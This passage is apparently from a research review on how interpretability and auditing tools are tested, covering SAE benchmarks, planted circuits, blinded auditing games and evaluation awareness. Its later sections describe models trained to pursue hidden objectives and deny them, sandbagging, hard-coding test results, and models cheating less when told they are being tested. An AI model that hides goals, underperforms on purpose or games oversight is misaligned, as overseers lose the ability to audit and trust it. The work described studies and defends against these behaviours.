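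An SAE can get most of the usual score with a large part of it fixed at random values, so a probing score of 0.72 means little without the comparison score of 0.69 from such an SAE.

### A larger test with related features

The features in Korznikov's test were independent of each other, unlike real concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. They arranged 10,880 of the features in trees. For example, a feature for poodles could be active only when the feature for dogs was, and never together with the feature for terriers. They also made some features tend to occur together. The SAEs they tested had only 4,096 entries, because real models probably have more features than any SAE has entries.

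They score recovery in two ways. The first, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), measures how well directions are recovered. It pairs each entry with a different true feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages their cosine similarities. Korznikov's count didn't require one-to-one pairs, so one entry could match several features. Best-match scoring of spike sorters doesn't require them either.

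The second score, F1, concerns timing. It treats each entry as a detector for the feature it resembles most and combines the detector's precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a feature is active in 80 samples and the entry in 100, with 72 in common, precision is 72%, recall is 90% and F1 is 0.80. An entry with exactly the right direction can still have a poor F1 because it is active too often.

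Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

Several results resemble what researchers have seen with SAEs on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs had the best features but reconstructed the activations relatively poorly.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well.
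- Probes with labels beat SAEs.
- Allowing more active entries raised recall and lowered precision.

This is some evidence that the synthetic data resemble real data in ways that matter, though Crowell and colleagues' work on single-cell simulators is a reminder that nobody knows which resemblances are enough.

*Matching pursuit* SAEs explained the most variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1. This type of SAE picks the entry that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more, which made reconstruction worse for every other type of SAE. Matching pursuit explained more of the variance as the overlap grew, while its MCC and F1 fell. It was using accidental overlaps between features to rebuild the activations without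 learning the features. A developer testing on a real model with only a reconstruction score would have mistaken this for an improvement.

### Testing the substitute scores

Developers of SAEs for real models rely on substitute scores, many of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether these scores pick out the better SAEs when the truth is known. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, using five types at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of three tests:

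- *Sparse probing* trains a classifier on the k most informative entries, for example to recognise whether a certain feature is active.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) deletes the N entries that matter most to a classifier for one category, and checks that classifiers for related categories still work.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two things, such as profession and gender. It deletes the N entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears.

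The table shows how well each test's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their ranking by the true scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none and −1 means the reverse order. The three numbers in each cell are for k = 1, 4 and 16 in sparse probing, and for N = 10, 100 and 500 in the other two tests.

| Test | Agreement with MCC | Agreement with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.55 / 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.45 / 0.46 |
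| TPP | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 | −0.69 / −0.57 / −0.49 |
| SCR | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 | 0.41 / −0.34 / −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked quality reasonably well, but scores on easy tasks were too high to distinguish good SAEs. With 16 entries and single features, nearly every SAE scored above 99%, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At its standard setting of N = 10, TPP was unrelated to MCC and negatively related to F1. Chanin also included a perfect SAE, made from the true directions and activations. SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at the same setting, though SCR otherwise looks acceptable there. When more entries were deleted, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores.

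Chanin also found reason to distrust these two tests in SAEs trained on Gemma-2, without relying on the synthetic data. With 500 entries deleted, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

Two other popular tests, automatic descriptions and the editing test, need real text or a real language model, so Chanin couldn't check them against known features. Instead he took a trained SAE for Gemma-2 and shuffled its decoder, so every entry had the wrong direction. The editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, but the scores for sparse probing and automatic descriptions stayed the same, because those tests use only the encoder. This helps explain Korznikov's results, since freezing the decoder at random values can affect a probing score only indirectly, through what the encoder learns.

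Scores also vary by chance from run to run. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE and estimated that two SAEs' scores on single-entry probing must differ by at least 0.035 before a single run of each can show which is better. The gap between Korznikov's trained SAE and the one with random directions was about 0.03, below that threshold. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, requires a difference of only 0.004. Chanin considers it the most reliable of the tests, but closely related SAEs were hard to separate even with it.

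### When the test and the tool share an assumption

All these synthetic activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is what an SAE assumes. Real features may not work this way. Some seem to be circular, for example, and don't lie along a single direction. As in the planted-group networks, a method can look good because it shares the generator's assumptions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum standard. Passing it is little evidence that an SAE will work on language models, but an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work when they don't. They also argue that poor SAE results on language models come at least partly from the SAEs themselves, and not only from features being nonlinear, as is often suggested, because the SAEs had trouble even with perfectly linear features. Real features may still be nonlinear, so both explanations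 could be true.

A sparse autoencoder that fails on synthetic data might still work on real activations, because synthetic data can be harder in some respects. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic test would only be more difficult, but theirs has unusually many features active at once, one for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. Both tests also give features essentially random directions, whereas training might arrange a real model's features so that those often active together interfere less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are related, so the right settings for a synthetic test are unknown.

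The finding that SAEs fall short is more secure than any ranking of them. Matryoshka SAEs did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on SynthSAEBench. The benchmark's family trees might have favored them, since they suit features arranged from general to specific, but they kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the trees. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types of SAE on the same benchmark, however, TopK came closest to the true features and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included TopK, and the two teams used different settings and slightly different scores for directions. Until someone reconciles the results, neither ranking is a good basis for choosing an SAE.

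Korznikov and colleagues discount TopK's success as an artefact of the simple synthetic data, because on Gemma-2, TopK SAEs with random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. This does not follow, since their main argument is that such scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features. The scores therefore cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

For the same reason, the evidence against two of the substitute scores, TPP and SCR, is stronger than the evidence for sparse probing. TPP and SCR failed even under favourable conditions, and they also failed on real SAEs, which is good reason to stop using them. Sparse probing passed on a benchmark whose features are linear by design, so it might still mislead where features are not linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to the benchmark, but they expect scoring to be difficult because a curved feature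 has no single direction for a dictionary entry to match.

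## Can auditors find a behaviour that someone else has trained into a model?

Gupta and colleagues tested circuit finders only on networks that contained a circuit, and ran each finder on the task the circuit performed. Someone auditing a real model must decide what to look for and judge whether an odd result means anything, without knowing whether there is anything to find. Physicists who search for gravitational waves have a way to test this kind of judgement.

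### A false gravitational wave

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, such as those two black holes send out as they spiral together. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly. The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy look for them by measuring minute movements of mirrors with lasers.

Physicists routinely test their software by adding simulated gravitational waves to recorded data. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, used many such signals to work out how far away the search could detect a merger. This measures a detection limit, but everyone knows which signals are simulated, so nobody has to decide whether one is real.

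In a *blind injection*, a few people secretly push the detectors' mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave, which makes the false signal a spike-in. Under the rules in *LIGO Virgo firedrills*, three or four people choose how many signals to inject, possibly none, and keep the details in a secret "envelope". Some of the detectors' channels record the injections, so the analysts promise not to look at them.

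On 16 September 2010 the two LIGO detectors recorded a strong signal of the expected kind. According to LIGO, the scientists on duty recognised it at once, and the collaborations alerted telescopes to look for an afterglow. They knew the signal might be false but treated it as real.

The analysts then had to estimate how often noise alone would produce such a signal. They shifted one detector's data in time against the other's, by more than a wave takes to travel between the sites. A real wave would then no longer match across the two detectors, so every match in the shifted data is an accident, and the data serve as a negative control. Abadie and colleagues report that 100 shifts were too few, because they showed only that such accidents happen less than once in 23 years. They then tried every shift in five-second steps over four months of data. This gave the equivalent of 200,000 years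 of data, which contained five matches at least as strong as the signal. That is one every 40,000 years, or about one every 7,000 years after allowing for the six categories of event in the search.

All five matches paired the signal itself at one detector with noise at the other. The analysts kept those few seconds of data, although leaving them out would have removed the matches and made the signal look even more convincing. They also ruled out earthquakes, weather and instrument faults. A committee checked the work, the collaborations drafted a paper announcing the discovery, and everyone voted that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, with about 400 people watching, the organisers opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was false.

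A test with openly labelled signals could have shown that the software would find this one, but not whether people would look hard enough for another explanation, choose a fair estimate of the noise, or agree on when to publish. An injection in the previous run had tested whether analysts would overrule an automatic check, which had marked that stretch of data as unreliable because the ground was shaking. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) concludes that they probably would have.

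A single injection isn't enough to measure recall, though, and the people who make it can make mistakes. Those who made the 2010 injection used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a sign error at one detector. They meant to imitate a neutron star merging with a black hole, but the analysts interpreted the signal as two black holes merging and placed it in the wrong part of the sky.

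### Human teams and hidden objectives

Marks and colleagues ran a similar exercise in 2025 with a language model they had trained to exploit errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's replies during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first read documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly like or dislike. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of them without admitting why. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the model put chocolate into every recipe and asked for tips. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate would not have found the objective that caused it.

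Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. This shows that a blinded audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to show how often. The usual 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the audit, because they now know the objective.

The game also used only models with a planted objective, so it could not show how often a team would report an objective that wasn't there. LIGO's analysts, by contrast, had to allow for the possibility that no signal had been injected.

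In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added benign models. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests than they could have, a behaviour known as *sandbagging*. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of working time to tell the two kinds apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception.

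The auditors caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three benign models. Their recall was 50% and their false discovery proportion was 75%. The probes pointed to a real sandbagger, but they also responded to the distracting habits.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also train the models, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, which is useful to a developer who only wants to remove the problem. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models, and only one team of auditors, to provide reliable error rates.

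### An automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues made audits repeatable by having a language model carry them out. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 56 target models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of training them in (on demonstrations or on documents) and two kinds of further training against admitting to them. Without the further training, many of the models admitted to their behaviour when asked.

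The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and configuration, more than 11,000 in all.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues plain text instead of chatting; a helper model writes many openings | 58.0% |
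| User sampling: the target writes the user's side of a chat; a helper model sets up many chats | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor chooses the first words of a reply; a helper model writes many versions | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the target model's internals. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, which means that much of the gain came from having many varied prompts.

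Five of the tools read or alter activations: honesty steering, a second kind of steering, SAEs, *activation oracles* (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and the *logit lens*, which converts activations from a middle layer into words as if they came from the last one. Their effect depended on how the behaviour had been trained in and how strictly the model had been trained not to confess it. With the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations. With the stricter training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on demonstrations.

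SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped a great deal with one model, which had been trained on documents and argued against AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 audits by chatting and in eight of 16 with an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance that led the auditor to ask about policy. But Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the gain might be smaller on an unfamiliar model. All 12 had the milder training, which might also explain part of the tools' advantage on them.

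Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest type was trained on demonstrations of the behaviour and then strictly trained not to confess to it, and no tool beat plain chat on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the success of interpretability tools varied widely across training methods even when the behaviour was equally strong, so differences in strength may not fully explain such gaps. A benchmark whose models were all trained the same way could therefore favour a tool that fails on models trained differently.

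### When evidence doesn't help the auditor

Some tools did well when tested on their own but failed to help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool on fixed prompts and gave the output to another language model, which judged whether it contained strong evidence of the behaviour. This judge was given the behaviour, so it had an easier task than the auditor, which had to work the behaviour out. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the results of tests. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

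In other cases the auditor didn't use the tool. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits where it had that tool without the helper. Tools could also distract the auditor. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as without them. With the summaries, its successes rose from 17 audits out of 64 to 41 for a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for a model that cares strongly about animal welfare. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor then investigated those faults.

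AuditBench therefore tests a tool together with a particular auditor, much as the false gravitational wave tested a whole collaboration. A developer who plans to use that combination needs this result, but it is weaker evidence about the tool alone. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable auditor might have made the connection to hard-coded tests.

The scoring also doesn't account for false accusations. Every target has a planted behaviour, and an auditor loses no points for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Auditors also get no credit for reporting a real quirk that Llama 3.3 already had.

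### The baseline without internal access

Suppose an auditor with an SAE discovers that a model flatters people. If the model flatters everyone who talks to it, the auditor could have discovered this without the SAE. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the *elicitation confounder* in *Pando*. To find out what internal access adds, a tester needs a second auditor that sees the same answers from the model but not the tool's output.

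The auditor has to see the same number of answers in each condition being compared, because seeing more of them helps by itself. AuditBench's comparisons do not ensure this. A single call to one of the tools with a helper could return 100 answers from the target, and tool output did not count towards the auditor's limit. The difference between 58.0% and 35.5% is therefore partly due to how much the auditor saw.

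Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions of a model's decision. Take the best accuracy that any method could achieve using the model's earlier answers, its own explanation and the new input. Adding the tool's output can raise this accuracy by at most the square root of half the extra information, where extra information is what the output provides about the decision beyond those three sources, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). If the output provides no extra information, the best possible accuracy stays the same.

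The Pando benchmark controls how much a model reveals about itself. It contains 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, for example about which cars to buy. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule uses between one and four of them. A two-field rule might be to buy a car built after 2015 only if it is red, and an older one only if it is not. A third of the models explain their decisions truthfully, a third give no explanation, and a third confidently cite fields that play no part in the rule.

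An automated auditor saw ten decisions, wrote down the rule it inferred and used that rule to predict 90 others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| What the auditor received | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
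| Plus relevance patching (RelP), a gradient-based method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Ten decisions, analysed by a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model's explanation of its behaviour was accurate, asking the model worked best. When the explanation was absent or false, the two gradient methods improved accuracy by roughly three to five points, and the other tools did not reliably improve it.

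The program in the last row had no access to the model's internals, yet with false explanations it did about as well as RelP, which makes the gradient methods look less impressive. It got more information from the same ten decisions than the language model did, partly because it was given the form of the rule, which a real auditor would not have. The limit that Zhong and colleagues prove applies to the best possible predictor, and their language model fell short of that. A tool could therefore help the language model just by making the ten decisions easier to interpret, without adding any information.

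Gradients had a clearer advantage in identifying which fields the rule used. When models gave no explanation, the F1 score was 78% with RelP, 68% for the program and 62% for the language model given only the decisions. But knowing the fields doesn't reveal the exact thresholds. With four-field rules, every method predicted only 57–61% of decisions correctly.

Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools' scores depended on in the car-buying models. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it explained 2%, while the field's name explained 47%. The logit lens scores mostly reflected what the model was reading, while RelP's reflected what affected the decision.

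Better tools may be possible, but Zhong and colleagues did not find one in a quick search. Their coding agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations, and the best improved on RelP's accuracy by only one or two points.

### Newer audits

By late 2026 these targets were old or small. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2 both date from 2024, and the Gemma model has only two billion parameters. Newer audits use better tools and auditors, but their targets have improved less.

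In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had studied, using a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. One part of their tool, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the descriptions can still contain false details. Without seeing the target's training data, automated auditors with an NLA could discover that the target was exploiting known errors in reward models. Earlier automated audits had succeeded only with access to that data or with an SAE trained on it.

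Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the auditor blind by choosing Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not learned about the published game. Keeping auditors blind will become harder as newer models train on text describing such benchmarks and their answers.

The researchers had prior knowledge too. They trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

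The elicitation confounder may also apply here. The part of the NLA that writes descriptions starts as a copy of the audited model, so it starts with whatever that model learned from the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA brings out this knowledge. One could test how much comes from the activations by running the same NLA on activations from a model that was never trained on the documents. If its descriptions still mentioned reward-model bias, the knowledge would be coming from the NLA.

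In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function whose two inputs were called "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after an automated investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the names had caused most of the errors. Experiments like this provide a known answer about what affects a behaviour, but not about the mechanism inside the model.

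Karvonen and colleagues then asked a language model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It always had the original conversation, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after hours of automated tuning. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

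All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. These behaviours often show up in activations as concepts that the prompt never mentioned. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient methods, the only tools that reliably helped in Pando. They also excluded tools that alter activations, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess.

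## Do planted mechanisms resemble those a model learns by itself?

Karvonen and colleagues' negative result is what one would expect if planted behaviours were easier to read than natural ones. It doesn't prove that they are, because the predictor had a different task from the auditors.

Laboratory medicine treats this as a question of *commutability*, meaning whether a control responds to measurement as natural material does. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, stress that commutability is specific to a pair of measurement procedures, so a control that is commutable for one pair may not be for another.

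### How laboratories check a control

To check whether a control is commutable, a laboratory measures a set of natural samples with two procedures and plots one set of results against the other. It fits a line and calculates a band that should contain 95% of further natural samples. Then it measures the control with both procedures. If the control's point falls inside the band, the control is commutable for that pair of procedures.

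*Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements* describes such a check with 30 nasal swabs and two antibody tests. Blood serum failed because its results fell well outside the band at the higher of two concentrations, so a laboratory that used serum as its standard could get wrong answers for nasal samples. Two other standards stayed inside the band at both concentrations.

Laboratories often have to use artificial material because natural material is scarce. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* explains that it is hard to collect enough cytomegalovirus from patients, so the makers of standards grow it in tissue culture. The World Health Organization's standard had a "matrix effect" in whole blood, meaning that the surrounding fluid altered the measurement. The ERCC controls, with their short tails, had a similar problem.

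The check compares the results of two procedures without using the true amount, so it is attractive for neural networks, where nobody knows the true mechanism of a natural model. Suppose the circuits that two tools find in natural models usually preserve about the same share of the model's behaviour, but on a planted circuit one tool's result preserves 90% and the other's 20%. The planted circuit is then not commutable for that pair of tools. Mueller and colleagues' results look a little like this. Patching every edge was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit, but they scored the two differently, which may explain the reversal.

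### What InterpBench compared

Gupta and colleagues directly compared planted and natural networks, although both kinds were small. For each task, they used a compiled network, a network trained with SIIT to follow the compiled program, and an ordinary network trained only to give the right answers.

For the task of tracking the fraction of x's, Gupta and colleagues plotted the distribution of weights in one matrix of the first MLP. The SIIT network's distribution was very similar to the ordinary network's, but the compiled network's was not. This is weak evidence, because shuffling the weights within the matrix would ruin the computation without changing the plot.

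The second comparison is closer to a test of commutability. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, Gupta and colleagues ran the circuit finder ACDC on all three kinds of network at a range of cutoffs. At each cutoff they set the activations of the components ACDC had rejected to average values and measured the network's remaining accuracy. As the cutoff changed, the SIIT networks' accuracy followed that of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did. The circuits in the SIIT networks also seemed harder to find than those in the compiled networks.

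So SIIT networks are a better stand-in for ordinary networks than compiled ones are, at least when testing ACDC. The comparison doesn't cover the gradient-based tools, and it measures activations only through their effect on accuracy. It also doesn't show that the ordinary network uses the same algorithm, since two different algorithms could lose accuracy at similar cutoffs. The ordinary networks are natural only in the sense that nobody chose their mechanism. They were trained on a single small task, while a language model learns thousands of things at once.

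### Traces of the planting

Fine-tuned language models have the opposite problem. They are large and realistic in most respects, but the planting itself can leave a mark.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for this mark in 33 model organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the planted subject. At each of the first five positions in the text, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer,

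δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

They then interpreted δ in two main ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and looked at which words came out. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions.

One organism had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The words recovered for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues added δ and asked for a joke about a barista, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". Across organism types, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the planted subject.

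Minder and colleagues gave these results to an automated investigator, and another model graded its description of the training on a scale of 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the description had the broad idea right.

| What the investigator had | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Differences, plus 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
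| No differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Most of the organisms had been trained on documents containing false facts. For those, an investigator could earn a grade of 2 by identifying only the topic, such as baking cakes, without learning any of the false claims.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can do better on all of them by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they ran the organism but replaced the part of its activations along δ with the original model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions of ordinary text got better in two of the three, so there the constant signal had been doing harm. (In the third, replacing activations along almost any direction was disruptive, so the result is hard to interpret.)

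Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so the traces come mostly from narrow training. A tool that does well on such organisms may have detected only that someone recently trained the model on cakes, without finding where the model stores a false baking temperature or how it uses that temperature in an answer. Detecting recent training would still help an auditor who suspects that someone has secretly fine-tuned a model on a narrow subject, but it would help much less with a behaviour that emerged from broad training.

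### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues kept the number of planted documents at 40,000 and varied the amount of added web text. Even 4,000 extra texts reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. But the smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so investigators may have failed in some cases because the facts were planted more weakly rather than hidden better.

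Szablewski and colleagues tried to plant behaviours in a way closer to natural learning. The developers of OLMo 2 have published all its training data, including the data for DPO, a late stage that trains the model on preferences. The researchers altered part of the DPO data and ran that stage again, so the model learned the planted behaviour, such as favouring Italian food, alongside everything else the stage teaches. They compared this method with six ways of adding the behaviour afterwards, and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of the model showed the behaviour about equally often.

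The integrated versions were often harder to read with activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens. Versions made by *distillation*, in which a model from another family learned the behaviour from the first model's transcripts, were generally much harder still. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods by difficulty changed with the behaviour, the tool and the model, so the differences between training methods in AuditBench are unlikely to arise simply because some methods hide behaviours better. The models had only about a billion parameters, and even the integrated versions learned the behaviour near the end of training.

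These results suggest that the usual organisms are too easy. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that they can also be too hard, because fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities, and a damaged model may be harder to interpret. The paper examined 80 of the Pando models, all trained to answer only yes or no. These models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality. Their written reasoning scored 46.7%, where 100% means that a judge can't tell it from the original's.

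Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models on the same rules using DPO, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, where the logit lens's success correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). These are correlations, and the models differed in other ways, but they suggest that when a tool fails on a damaged model, the damage may be the cause.

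The traces can therefore make a planted behaviour unnaturally easy and the damage can make it unnaturally hard, even in the same model. The remedies also conflict. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data indiscriminately, because the organisms trained on demonstrations mixed with chat became worse at chat and their reasoning looked less natural. Szablewski and colleagues later found many duplicates in the chat data they had mixed in, which may partly explain the decline. Minder and colleagues had mixed in web text instead, so their finding doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues'. Zhong and colleagues tried adding general-purpose data to the Pando training and saw no benefit.

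Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to average the planted model with the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_planted.

The behaviour is at full strength at q = 1 and gone at q = 0. The experimenter looks for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and undoes most of the damage. When the planted changes are in an adapter, this only means multiplying them by q, which takes almost no effort. But the changes keep the same directions, so I would not expect scaling to make a mechanism added late resemble one the model learned by itself.

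### Late, narrow and alone

Researchers usually plant a mechanism after the model has learned everything else. The Pando adapters have *rank* 8, which means that the planted change to each weight matrix can alter its output in at most eight directions. They were added to Gemma-2-2B, which uses 2,304 numbers to represent each position. Sah's arithmetic circuits also occupied only a tiny share of the weights. A mechanism that a model learns by itself is not confined in this way. It develops while the rest of the model is still changing, shares dimensions and components with other mechanisms, and may have backups.

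Experimenters also tend to plant only one mechanism in each model. Each InterpBench network has one circuit, and each Pando model has one rule. A tool therefore never has to tell two planted mechanisms apart, although in a language model it does have to distinguish the planted one from everything the model learned by itself.

Because fine-tuning comes late in training, the behaviours it adds may have natural parts, which compiled circuits lack. Minder and colleagues cite earlier research showing that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. A model trained to flatter people probably reuses what it had already learned about praise, so much of the mechanism could be natural even if the change that switches it on is not.

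### Models that suspect a test

Unlike an RNA molecule used as a control, a language model can suspect that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on tests of new models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

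A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

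A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for unspoken awareness. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded from the tools' output that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Using interpretability tools to check whether an interpretability test is fair would also be circular.

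A capable model that recognises an audit might hide its planted behaviour from the auditor, or its activations might differ from those in normal use even if its behaviour does not. Sheshadri and colleagues' synthetic documents might add to the problem. They describe evaluations in which testers observed the behaviour, so a model trained on them could associate that behaviour with being tested. Most of the organisms described so far are small or old, and awareness of testing probably affects them less. It will matter more as researchers plant behaviours in newer models.

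### What a failure rules out

The best reply to all these objections is that a planted mechanism doesn't have to be natural to be useful. It only has to be at least as easy to find as a natural one. If it is, then for any tool

recall on natural mechanisms ≤ recall on planted mechanisms.

A tool's success rate on planted mechanisms is an upper limit on its success rate on natural ones. A tool that finds 90% of planted mechanisms, for example, might find anywhere from none to 90% of natural ones. Tests with planted mechanisms can therefore rule tools out more firmly than they can certify them. Zhong and colleagues defend Pando on these grounds, accepting that success on it guarantees nothing about harder cases but arguing that tools which fail with simple rules and clearly labelled inputs are unlikely to work in a real audit. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument for InterpBench.

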